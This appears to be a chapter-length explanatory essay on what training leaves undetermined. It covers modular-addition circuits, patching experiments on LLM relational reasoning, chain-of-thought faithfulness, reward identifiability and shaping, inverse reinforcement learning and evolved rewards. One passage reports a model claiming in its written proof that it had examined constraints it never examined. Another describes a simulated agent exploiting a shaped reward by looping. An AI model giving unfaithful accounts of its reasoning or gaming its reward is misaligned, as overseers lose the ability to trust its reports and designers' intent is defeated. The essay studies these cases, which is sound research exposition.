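In the *pizza* algorithm, the network computes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. For example, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is on the same line as the midpoint of 12 and 1, and that line represents the answer 1. The network finds the line nearest the midpoint, which is like finding the slice of a pizza that a point is on.

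The two algorithms give each possible answer $c$ a different score:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, and $w$ is the angle between one number and the next. Both scores are normally highest for the correct sum. The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks to zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a twelve-hour face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish these pairs even though their sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause mistakes. A network can compensate by using several circles that space the numbers differently.

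Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell which algorithm a network had learned. They reduced each network to a single circle. A network without working attention failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts, as the pizza algorithm predicts, and got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. A network with ordinary attention had no such weak spots and got every sum right with three circles. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the first network's scores on each circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

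The training data was the same in both cases, so it didn't determine which algorithm a network learned. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could lead it to a different one. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm at once, and others learned something more complicated.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later argued that the two algorithms are both approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 11. Similarly, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the groups together single out the right one. In one of the pizza networks from 2023, for example, a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers four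 steps away on either side. The clock networks show the same kind of pattern.

Whether these networks use one algorithm or two therefore depends on how detailed the description is. The finer differences still matter, because only the pizza algorithm has trouble with opposite numbers.

### One scale or two links

Nobody can yet analyze a large language model so completely, but researchers can edit its internal states and see how its answers change. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, did this for relations stated in a prompt, such as "Alice is taller than Beth. Beth is taller than Carol." A model might place all three women on one height scale as it reads, then use that scale to answer whether Carol is shorter than Alice. Or it might store the two comparisons separately and combine them only when it gets the question.

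Qin and colleagues tested 11 models whose internal values can be inspected. They were three versions of Google's Gemma 3, two of Meta's Llama 3.1 and six of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The 14 settings included comparisons of age, height, speed and position, along with family trees, company hierarchies and networks of genes. The models had to answer in one word, with no chain of thought. Those with more than about ten billion parameters could usually answer correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

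As a model reads a prompt, it produces a list of numbers for each word at each of its layers. Qin and colleagues recorded these numbers for two prompts, replaced some of one prompt's numbers with the other's, and then asked the model a question. They call this a *mosaic* experiment.

One of these experiments tested how a model connects names to relations. The main prompt was "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The second prompt put Daisy, Eve and Fiona in the same roles. Qin and colleagues replaced the numbers for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve". If the model had stored "has mother Daisy" as a property of Eve, it should have given Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead, it gave Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter. Eve had taken Beth's place in the family, which means the model represents the places separately from the names that fill them. The pattern was similar in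 every setting where the model could do the task.

In most settings, Qin and colleagues could also move a name to a different role by addition. They took the numbers for one name in two different roles and subtracted one set from the other. Adding the difference to another name's numbers moved that name from one role to the other. The exceptions were all in the ordering tasks, which include the comparative questions. Qin and colleagues suspect that in these tasks the model also keeps copies of the information at later words, and their edit didn't change those copies.

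To test the two links against the single scale, they used prompts that differed only in the first relation. The logic is clearest in the setting with exact ages:

| | Alice and Beth | Beth and Carol | Alice and Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | Alice is one year older | Beth is one year older | Alice is two years older |
| Donor prompt | Alice is one year younger | Beth is one year older | Same age |
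| Mosaic, if the model joins links | Alice is one year older | Beth is one year older | Alice is two years older |
| Mosaic, if the model uses one scale | Alice is one year older | Unclear | Same age |

The mosaic takes the second relation and Carol from the donor prompt. The second relation is the same in both prompts, so the swap doesn't change the answer of a model that stores links. A model with a single scale has already worked out Carol's position in the donor prompt, where she is as old as Alice, and it keeps that position in the mosaic. Across models and settings, the answers generally matched those expected from stored links, so the models had mostly stored the relations as they read them and combined them when asked.

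The clearest exceptions were in the family trees. When Qin and colleagues swapped the main and donor prompts, some of Gemma's answers followed the donor, as if the model had computed Carol's position in advance. But its answer to another question about the same mosaic followed the links. Gemma may therefore hold both kinds of information and use one or the other depending on the question.

The evidence from height comparisons is also weaker than it looks. If Alice is shorter than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol, we can't tell whether Alice is taller than Carol. A model with one scale should therefore switch to "Unknown" when it receives Carol from such a prompt. But the models don't reliably answer "Unknown" even when it is correct, so their answers are hard to interpret whether or not they change.

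People asked about cities seem to compare impressions of size, which is closer to the single scale. But Qin and colleagues studied relations that a model had just read, and a model comparing Hamburg with Cologne from its training data might do it quite differently.

### What counts as evidence of the route

A correct answer is weak evidence of how a model reached it. A model that always answers "Yes" gets half of the paired questions right, and the clock and the pizza can both add correctly. A hard problem narrows the possibilities less than one might expect. Arcuschin and colleagues also gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and examined the reasoning behind the correct answers. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers $n$ there are positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with

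$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n.$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only $n = 1$ works. To rule out every larger $n$, it tried a single example with $n = 2$ and then wrote that it had examined the constraints carefully, though its reasoning contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model labeled this step invalid. Its written argument does not prove the answer, however the model arrived at it.

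A stated explanation can therefore be more useful for rejecting an answer than for certifying one, as Arcuschin and colleagues conclude. They also stress that most of the reasoning they saw was faithful. But a reader can't identify the exceptions by checking whether the answer is right. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured faithfulness step by step. For each step, they identified the earlier steps that logically support it, then estimated how much the other earlier steps still influenced the model. The larger the share of this hidden influence, the less faithful the reasoning. On mathematical problems and questions that combine several facts, the model's predictions were consistently more uncertain when its reasoning was less faithful, but faithfulness had only a weak or inconsistent relation to whether the answer was correct. Their measure takes the question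 as given, so it would probably miss a bias that comes straight from the question's wording, such as a lean towards "Yes".

Internal measurements give better evidence of how a model reaches its answer, especially when a researcher changes something inside the model and correctly predicts the new answer. But the result may hold only for one form of the question. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", Gemma has to find the right place in the family and then retrieve the name that fills it. Qin and colleagues found that Gemma could still answer "Is Beth's mother Alice?" after they removed the information it needs to retrieve the name. It can apparently compare the places of the two women without retrieving a name.

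A model may also have more than one working route to the same answer. Qin and colleagues removed information about names from Gemma's memory bit by bit to find which parts it needs to answer "Who is" questions. About 1% of the stored items were enough. At some stages of the search, though, the removed items were also enough by themselves. The researchers found a route that works, but the model may not depend on it when nothing has been removed.

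## What does a reward leave undetermined?

Networks trained on the same sums could learn either the clock method or the pizza method. In reinforcement learning, researchers can work out exactly how much a reward leaves undetermined. Many policies are usually equally good under the same reward, and researchers who observe a policy can usually find many rewards that fit it.

### Ties between policies

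The four-by-four grid described earlier has 512 optimal policies that always make the same choice in the same square. If a policy may also choose at random, there are infinitely many. In a square where right and up are both worth $v$, a policy that goes right with probability $p$ expects

$$p\,v + (1-p)\,v = v,$$

whatever $p$ is. In any problem with discounting, a policy that picks only among the best actions is optimal, in whatever proportions it mixes them.

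A designer can break some of these ties by changing the score. Discounting favours short paths, as the penalty per step did. If arrival earns 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, a path of six steps earns $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ and a path of eight earns $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. But the twenty shortest paths still tie under either change.

A bonus for randomness does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the standard version, in which a system earns an extra $\lambda H$ at every step. $H$ is the *entropy* of its choice, a measure that is zero if the system is certain to take one action and highest if all actions are equally likely. There is then a single optimal policy, which takes each action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

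$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is what the system can expect after taking that action, including later bonuses. If two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the system takes the better one 73% of the time. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, it almost always does.

With a very small bonus on the grid and no discounting, all twenty shortest paths become equally likely. A system that has moved one square right from the start has ten shortest paths left. Six of them begin by going up, so it goes up 60% of the time. The bonus breaks every tie by adding a preference for squares with more shortest paths left, which was not part of the task of reaching the corner quickly.

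### From a policy back to a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and tries to find the reward behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Copying a driver's policy is enough to imitate the driver on a familiar road, but knowing what the driver wants helps to predict what they would do on a different road. Economists were interested in the problem for a similar reason, since a change in regulation may change people's decisions even if their preferences stay the same.

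Some rewards fit any behaviour. Suppose a system receives a reward of 1 at every step, forever, regardless of what it does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ under every policy, so every policy is optimal. (A reward of $-1$ per step that stops at a goal is different, because reaching the goal sooner gives a higher return.) An observer watching a system act can therefore never rule out that it is indifferent to everything. The observer also can't rule out a reward that is positive for whatever the system does in each state and zero for any other action.

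Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. This excludes the constant reward, under which the margin is zero. However, the preference for a wide margin comes from the researcher, and the system's behaviour gives no evidence for it.

### Adding a potential

Researchers found a large family of equivalent rewards while trying to make systems learn faster. A system rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before reaching it, so designers often add small rewards for progress. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

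Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), on a 1999 paper with the same title, reduce the problem to a few positions in a row. Each step loses 1, and the step into the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still loses 1. The system can then go forward and back forever, gaining 1 each time. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the same loop loses 2, and going to the goal is best again.

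In the original *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell turned this remedy into a general rule called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For example, a system might need two steps to reach a goal worth 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The potential is 2 at the start, 5 in the middle and 0 at the goal.

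| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Return | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 2.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −1.1 |

The return has fallen by 2, which is the potential of the starting state. The middle state's potential cancels out, because the first step adds 0.9 × 5 and the second subtracts 5, which is discounted to 0.9 × 5. A detour through a fourth state, with a potential of 7, would take three steps and have an original return of 0.81. Its shaped rewards are 4.3, −2.5 and −4, so its return also falls by 2, to −1.19.

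Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the general formula. Over a path of $T$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the return changes from $G$ to

$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

They compare this with physics, where the work gravity does on a hiker depends on the heights at the start and end of the walk, not on the path between them. The final term has to vanish, which it does if the goal's potential is zero, or if the path never ends and the potentials are bounded. If the goal in the example had a potential of 10, this term would add 8.1 to the direct route's return but only 7.29 to the detour's, so the two returns would shift by different amounts.

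The total reward of every path from the start changes by the same amount, so the best path stays the best. As Klassen points out, the value of every policy in a state $s$ falls by $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of all policies stays the same. But the individual rewards look very different from the originals. In the example, someone who saw only the shaped rewards might think the goal was a place to avoid, since entering it gives a reward of $-4$.

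Shaping also makes it hard to distinguish the rewards a learner receives from the expectations it started with. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with estimates of future reward based on the potentials. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies they behave indistinguishably.

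Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that potential-based shaping is the only addition to a reward that is safe in every environment, because any other would make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Jenner and colleagues showed that this holds even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, as long as the system might be able to choose among the rest. Designers have more freedom in a single, known environment. On the grid, for example, they could subtract 50 from the reward for a wrong turn that the system would not have taken anyway.

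### What different kinds of data can settle

A person can give evidence about a reward by demonstrating behaviour, stating the return of each path, or choosing the better of two paths. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of each kind, assuming a finite environment whose workings are known.

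| Unlimited data | What can still vary in the reward |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in each state | Anything that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |
| How often a noisily rational agent takes each action | Potential-based shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results |
| Exact returns of complete paths | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and rewards for steps that cannot be reached |
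| Noisy choices between complete paths | Shaping with equal potentials at all possible starts, and rewards for steps that cannot be reached |
| Noisy choices between parts of paths | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free choices between parts of paths | Always the scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

A person who makes mistakes gives more information than one who never does, under a particular model of noise in which mistakes become rarer as the difference in value grows. If someone always takes the better of two routes, an observer learns only that it is better. If they take it 73% of the time, the observer can calculate how much better it is, relative to the level of noise.

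The size of the difference between rewards matters when a choice involves a gamble. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 4. Changing the 4 to 2.5 would not affect error-free choices between them. But a coin toss between the worst and best outcomes has an expected reward of 2.5 before the change and 1.75 after it, so it is better than a certain 2 only before the change.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues found that most of these kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in that environment, though error-free choices between parts of paths are sometimes not enough. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another.

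Suppose a lever opens room A half the time and room B otherwise, and the true reward is 0.5 for either room. A reward of 100 for A and −99 for B has the same average, so demonstrations with this lever can't distinguish the two rewards. If the second reward is learned and the lever is then changed to always open A, the learned reward for pulling it is 100 instead of 0.5, and if it always opens B, the learned reward is −99. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the new environment works differently, the learned reward can have any average value and still fit the old data. The result requires a reward that can depend on where an action leads. It describes the worst case among the rewards that fit, and a learning method may choose a better one.

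### Recovering a reward from two agents

Behaviour in more than one environment can remove most of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues studied an agent with the bonus for randomness, and assumed that an observer knows its exact policy, its discount factor, the size of its bonus and how its environment works. For a reward $f(s,a)$ that depends only on the state and the action, they proved that one such agent is never enough. The observer can choose any function $v(s)$ as the value of each state, and exactly one reward will then fit:

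$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The terms in $v$ are a potential, averaged over the places where the action might lead. With 16 states and four actions in each, there are 64 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 48 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 16 numbers remain free, one for each state.

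Economists who study choices over time had found the same limit, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published a similar theorem in 2002. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no estimation method can overcome this limit, because the equivalent rewards would produce exactly the same data.

The free numbers reflect the fact that an agent may take an action for its own sake or for what it leads to. Suppose two people with the same tastes choose whether to take a course whose benefits all arrive one step later. The patient one has a discount factor of 0.9 and the impatient one 0.5. From the frequency of their choices, an observer works out that the course is worth 1.0 to the patient person and 0.6 to the impatient one. If the course itself is worth $r$ and its later benefits $F$, then

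$$r + 0.9F = 1.0, \qquad r + 0.5F = 0.6,$$

so $F = 1$ and $r = 0.1$. They take the course mostly for what comes after it. If it had been worth 1.0 to both of them, they would have been taking it entirely for its own sake.

Cao and colleagues proved that two agents are enough in general if they have the same reward, differ in their discount factors or in how their environments respond, and meet one further condition. Suppose two different rewards both fit both agents. The difference between these rewards must then be something that each agent's behaviour leaves open, so there are functions $w$ and $\tilde{w}$ with

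$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde{w}(s) - \tilde{\gamma} \sum_{s'} \tilde{P}(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde{w}(s')$$

for every state and action, where the marks on the right denote the second agent. The condition is that this equation can hold only if $w$ or $\tilde{w}$ is constant. The two rewards then differ by a constant, and a constant has no effect on what either agent does. The condition fails if the agents' actions have no influence on what happens next, because a difference in patience then reveals nothing. It can also hold so narrowly that small errors in the estimated policies produce large errors in the reward.

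Prediction may not require fully identifying the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that a reward learned from sufficiently varied environments will transfer to new ones, even if it isn't fully identified.

### The planner and the reward

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. With real people, the observer has to infer this too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this mapping the *planner*, a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and gives a policy $p(R)$. The planner includes all of a person's biases and mistakes.

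For any planner $p$, there is an opposite planner $-p$, which does with each reward what $p$ would do with its negative. It follows that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

A person who loves chocolate and is good at getting it behaves exactly like a person who hates chocolate and is just as good at defeating their own wishes. New situations can distinguish patient people from impatient ones, but not these two people, because reversing both what someone wants and whether they act for or against it leaves their behavior unchanged in every environment.

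The same problem affects the test of telling someone the populations of two cities. If a tourist who picked Heidelberg over Bochum then switches to Bochum, the tourist seems to have been aiming at size, not fame. But both answers fit equally well with a tourist who wants to name the *smaller* city and systematically does the opposite of what would achieve that.

Most people would reject that description as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens the program, so we can't use simplicity to choose the chocolate lover over the self-defeating chocolate hater. Other strange descriptions may even be shorter than the sensible one. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to follow this policy. In another, the person wants,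 at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing.

A sensible description would have to include the details of human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to reproduce such differences and also classify them as mistakes.

This second part of the argument is less secure than the first. The length of a program depends on the language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some contrived languages the sensible description would be the shortest. Their claim that it is more complex is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. The argument from cancelling minus signs requires only a language that can express negation briefly.

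Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss the objection that people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. They reply that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. They argue that nobody could have learned these *normative assumptions* from behaviour alone. A machine would need some of them too, though perhaps only a few.

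Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result more narrowly, as applying to methods that learn the planner and the reward together from a single stream of behaviour and select whichever pair is simplest overall. Researchers can instead take the planner from psychology, which suggests, for example, that people discount the future less consistently than the standard formula implies. They can also learn the planner in a separate step, as Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019, though they ran into serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, so they think the important question is how much error in the planner an inference can tolerate. They cite experiments in which a wrong planner led to large errors in the inferred reward and a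 better one reduced them.

These replies show how people and machines can make progress in practice, but they don't refute the theorem, because each uses information from outside the observed behaviour. So does the response that no animal could survive if it reliably did what it hated. That is probably right, but it is a premise about evolution. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a related idea, that apparent biases are efficient ways to pursue a goal with limited computation in the environment where humans evolved. They object that this would treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they think is clearly false.

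### Tasks that no reward can express

In every case so far, the right reward has existed, even if an observer couldn't identify it. Richard Sutton and Michael Littman have proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this for *Markov* rewards, the usual kind, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

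Abel and colleagues considered three kinds of task that a designer might have in mind:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should do better than every other policy
- an order of policies, such as a few excellent ones, some good ones and some to avoid
- an order of paths, such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least get halfway in under twenty"

For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies take each action in exactly one of the states. For instance, a machine might enter room A and then room B, and have to press a red or a blue button in each. The designer accepts red then blue, or blue then red, but not the same colour twice.

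Let $A_r$ and $A_b$ be the rewards for red and blue in room A, and $B_r$ and $B_b$ the rewards in room B, after any discount. The four policies earn:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue | Yes | $A_r + B_b$ |
| Blue, red | Yes | $A_b + B_r$ |
| Red, red | No | $A_r + B_r$ |
| Blue, blue | No | $A_b + B_b$ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to $A_r + A_b + B_r + B_b$, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The designer therefore cannot choose numbers that make both unacceptable policies earn less than both acceptable ones. If the acceptable policies tie for the best return, the unacceptable policies must tie with them.

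The right button in room B depends on what the machine did in room A, but the reward in room B can't depend on that. If the designer adds the first colour to the description of the state, a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour in room B solves the problem. Abel and colleagues describe a similar case on a grid in a summary of their work for DeepMind. The task is to go all the way round an obstacle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and you can't tell that from its position alone.

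A reward can express some tasks only if acceptable policies are allowed to earn different amounts. Suppose that the only unacceptable policy is to press blue twice. If the other three policies had to earn the same amount, red and blue would have to earn the same reward in each room, so pressing blue twice would earn as much as the rest. If the acceptable policies only have to earn more than the unacceptable one, the designer can give a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue. Without discounting, pressing red twice then earns 2, the mixed policies earn 1, and pressing blue twice earns 0.

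Abel and colleagues also devised an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, so tasks without one aren't limited to specially constructed examples. The proportion of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

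These results are about expressing a task exactly. A designer who would accept either order of buttons can reward the machine for pressing red in room A and blue in room B. The machine will then do something acceptable, but the reward excludes the opposite order, which the task also allowed.

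## How do evolution and culture set goals for people?

Armstrong and Mindermann thought it clearly false that people have roughly the same goals as evolution. Strictly speaking, evolution has no goals. Natural selection is a *selection process* in which traits that lead to more descendants become more common and other traits become rarer. This can happen even if animals want only the things that led to descendants in the past, such as food, warmth and sex, and not descendants themselves. These wants are called *proximate drives*. People also pick up goals from one another and invent some of their own.

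### The taste for sugar

Biologists call success in leaving descendants *fitness*. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) applies the word to inherited designs rather than individuals, because fitness is the success a design can be expected to have. A bird with excellent wings may die in a storm before it breeds, but that doesn't make its wings a bad design.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued against the idea that people and animals try to maximise their fitness. Robin Dunbar had suggested in 1988 that social behaviour varies within a species because a single rule, such as "maximise the number of offspring you rear", produces different behaviour in different circumstances. Reproduction would then be the goal criterion, and everything else people do would be a means to it.

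Tooby and Cosmides objected that this gets the causes wrong. An organism has its genes from conception, and the selection that produced them took place earlier, under earlier conditions. Selection today may change later generations, but it can't explain how living people behave. People inherit mechanisms that respond to certain cues in certain ways, and these still promote fitness only where the present resembles the past. Some of these mechanisms seek goals, in that they represent a state of the world and regulate behaviour until it comes about. But the goal is the state the mechanism represents, such as a full stomach, and not the reproductive advantage that explains why the mechanism exists. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) therefore call organisms "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers".

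The standard example is the taste for sugar. Sugar and fat were scarce sources of energy for early humans, so people who enjoyed them and worked to get them tended to do better. Many people now have more than enough of both but still like the taste. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste followed fitness directly, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

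Artificial sweeteners separate sweetness from energy, much as Heidelberg and Bochum separate fame from size. In 1950, the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats would learn a task to get saccharin, which has no food value. The rats may have mistaken it for food, but people enjoy sweetened drinks even when they know the drinks have no calories. Like the system that still answers "Geneva" after receiving both populations, they go for the same thing despite the information. Rats respond to more than sweetness, and will also learn to prefer a flavour if an experimenter pumps sugar into their stomachs whenever they taste it. But a mechanism that detects calories in the stomach is also a proximate drive.

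### Why wanting descendants might not work

A desire for descendants has an apparent advantage over a taste for sugar, because it would still give the right answer once food became plentiful. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels found that an agent that fully understands how the world works does best if it wants only descendants. They also found that an agent without that understanding can do better if it also values intermediate things, such as eating and sex.

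Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. They imagine a learner $A$ that could receive any of a set of rewards $r$. The learner lives in an environment $E$, drawn at random from a range of possible ones, and learns to get as much reward as it can. Its life produces a history $h$, with a fitness $F(h)$. The best reward is the one whose learner has the highest expected fitness:

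$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

During its life, the learner searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. An outer search compares whole lives to find the reward that produces the fittest ones. Fitness itself is one of the candidate rewards, so the best reward produces lives at least as fit as rewarding fitness directly would, and possibly fitter.

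In one of their simulations, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Each time it ate, it stopped being hungry for one step and gained one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink thirst came back with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The locations of the food and water changed from one life to the next.

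Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and thirsty. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower when the agent is thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties worked well. If the reward for not being thirsty was too high, the agent drank so much that it didn't eat enough.

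The water was in a different place in each life, so every agent had to learn where it was. But an agent always had to drink before it could eat, and the reward could encode that rule in advance. An agent rewarded only for eating had to learn the rule from meals that came many steps after the drink.

The gap between reward and fitness is much larger in a later simulation by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A bird looked for worms in a small maze of three corridors. There was one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and the bird couldn't see the worm until it got there. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

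| Reward | Worms eaten (average) |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so that the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Best found | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms did far worse than one rewarded for nothing. It planned its moves with a model of the maze that didn't track where it had just looked, so it got stuck when the model kept predicting worms where it had found them before. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to novelty, which was worth $1 - 1/c$ for an action the bird had last taken in that square $c$ steps ago. Before weighting, repeating an action earned no novelty reward after one step and 0.9 after ten. This novelty reward was enough to make the bird go round the corridors systematically.

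The novelty reward made up for the bird's poor memory. Potential-based shaping couldn't have done this, because it doesn't change how policies rank, and here the policy that looked best by fitness alone got stuck. A bird with a good memory would have benefited less from the novelty reward. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as on the environment and the measure of fitness.

A third simulation produced something like play. The agent could open two boxes, but they contained no food until halfway through its life. The best reward function gave a hungry agent a slightly higher reward whenever a box was half open, so the agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes and had already learned how to open them when the food arrived.

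Real animals also explore without any obvious benefit. Singh and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry rats explored instead of eating, or crossed electrified grids to reach a new place, and monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. The psychologist Clark Hull's older theory held that such behaviour appeals to animals because they have learned to associate it with food or some other bodily need. But children begin to explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much of an association, and exploration keeps its appeal when nothing follows from it, whereas a learned association usually fades. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) favours theories in which reward comes from keeping the body's essential variables within safe limits. Those theories explain thirst well, but they less easily explain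 why a monkey would press a bar to look out of a window.

The simulations show that a reward other than fitness can be best, but not how evolution found the rewards that people have. Singh and colleagues wrote the fitness function themselves and tested thousands of rewards one by one. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation closer to nature, in which nobody scores the agents. Each agent inherits a reward from its parent, and its chances of reproducing and dying depend on its age and stored energy.

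### Thirteen brains for one task

Selection can also set a goal without specifying how to meet it. In *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017), artificial organisms called *animats* had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. They could move left or right and had brains of at most eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. Fifty separate populations started with no connections between these elements and evolved for 60,000 generations. The animats that correctly caught or avoided the most blocks had the most offspring.

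Thirteen of the 50 populations reached a perfect score, with a variety of behaviour and wiring. In seven of them, signals passed only from the sensors towards the motors. The other six had recurrent connections that let signals feed back. Selection could not favour either design, because both got every block right.

When the animats had a harder task that took more memory, catching blocks of sizes 3 and 6 while avoiding sizes 4 and 5, they did evolve brains whose parts influenced one another more. Albantakis notes that a one-way network could in principle do any such task if it had enough elements and time. The advantage of feedback may therefore come from the limit on the brains' size.

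The rule "catch small blocks and avoid large ones" exactly describes what a perfect animat does, but it is hard to find inside one. Two hidden elements were enough for a perfect score. Even in a larger kind of animat, with ten hidden elements and a similar task, the brain's internal states carried only about 0.6 bits of information about the blocks beyond what the sensors were supplying at that moment. (A full bit would settle one yes-or-no question, such as whether a block is large.) The rule was in the program that decided which animats would reproduce. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to make it the animat's own goal.

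### Copying the goal or copying the route

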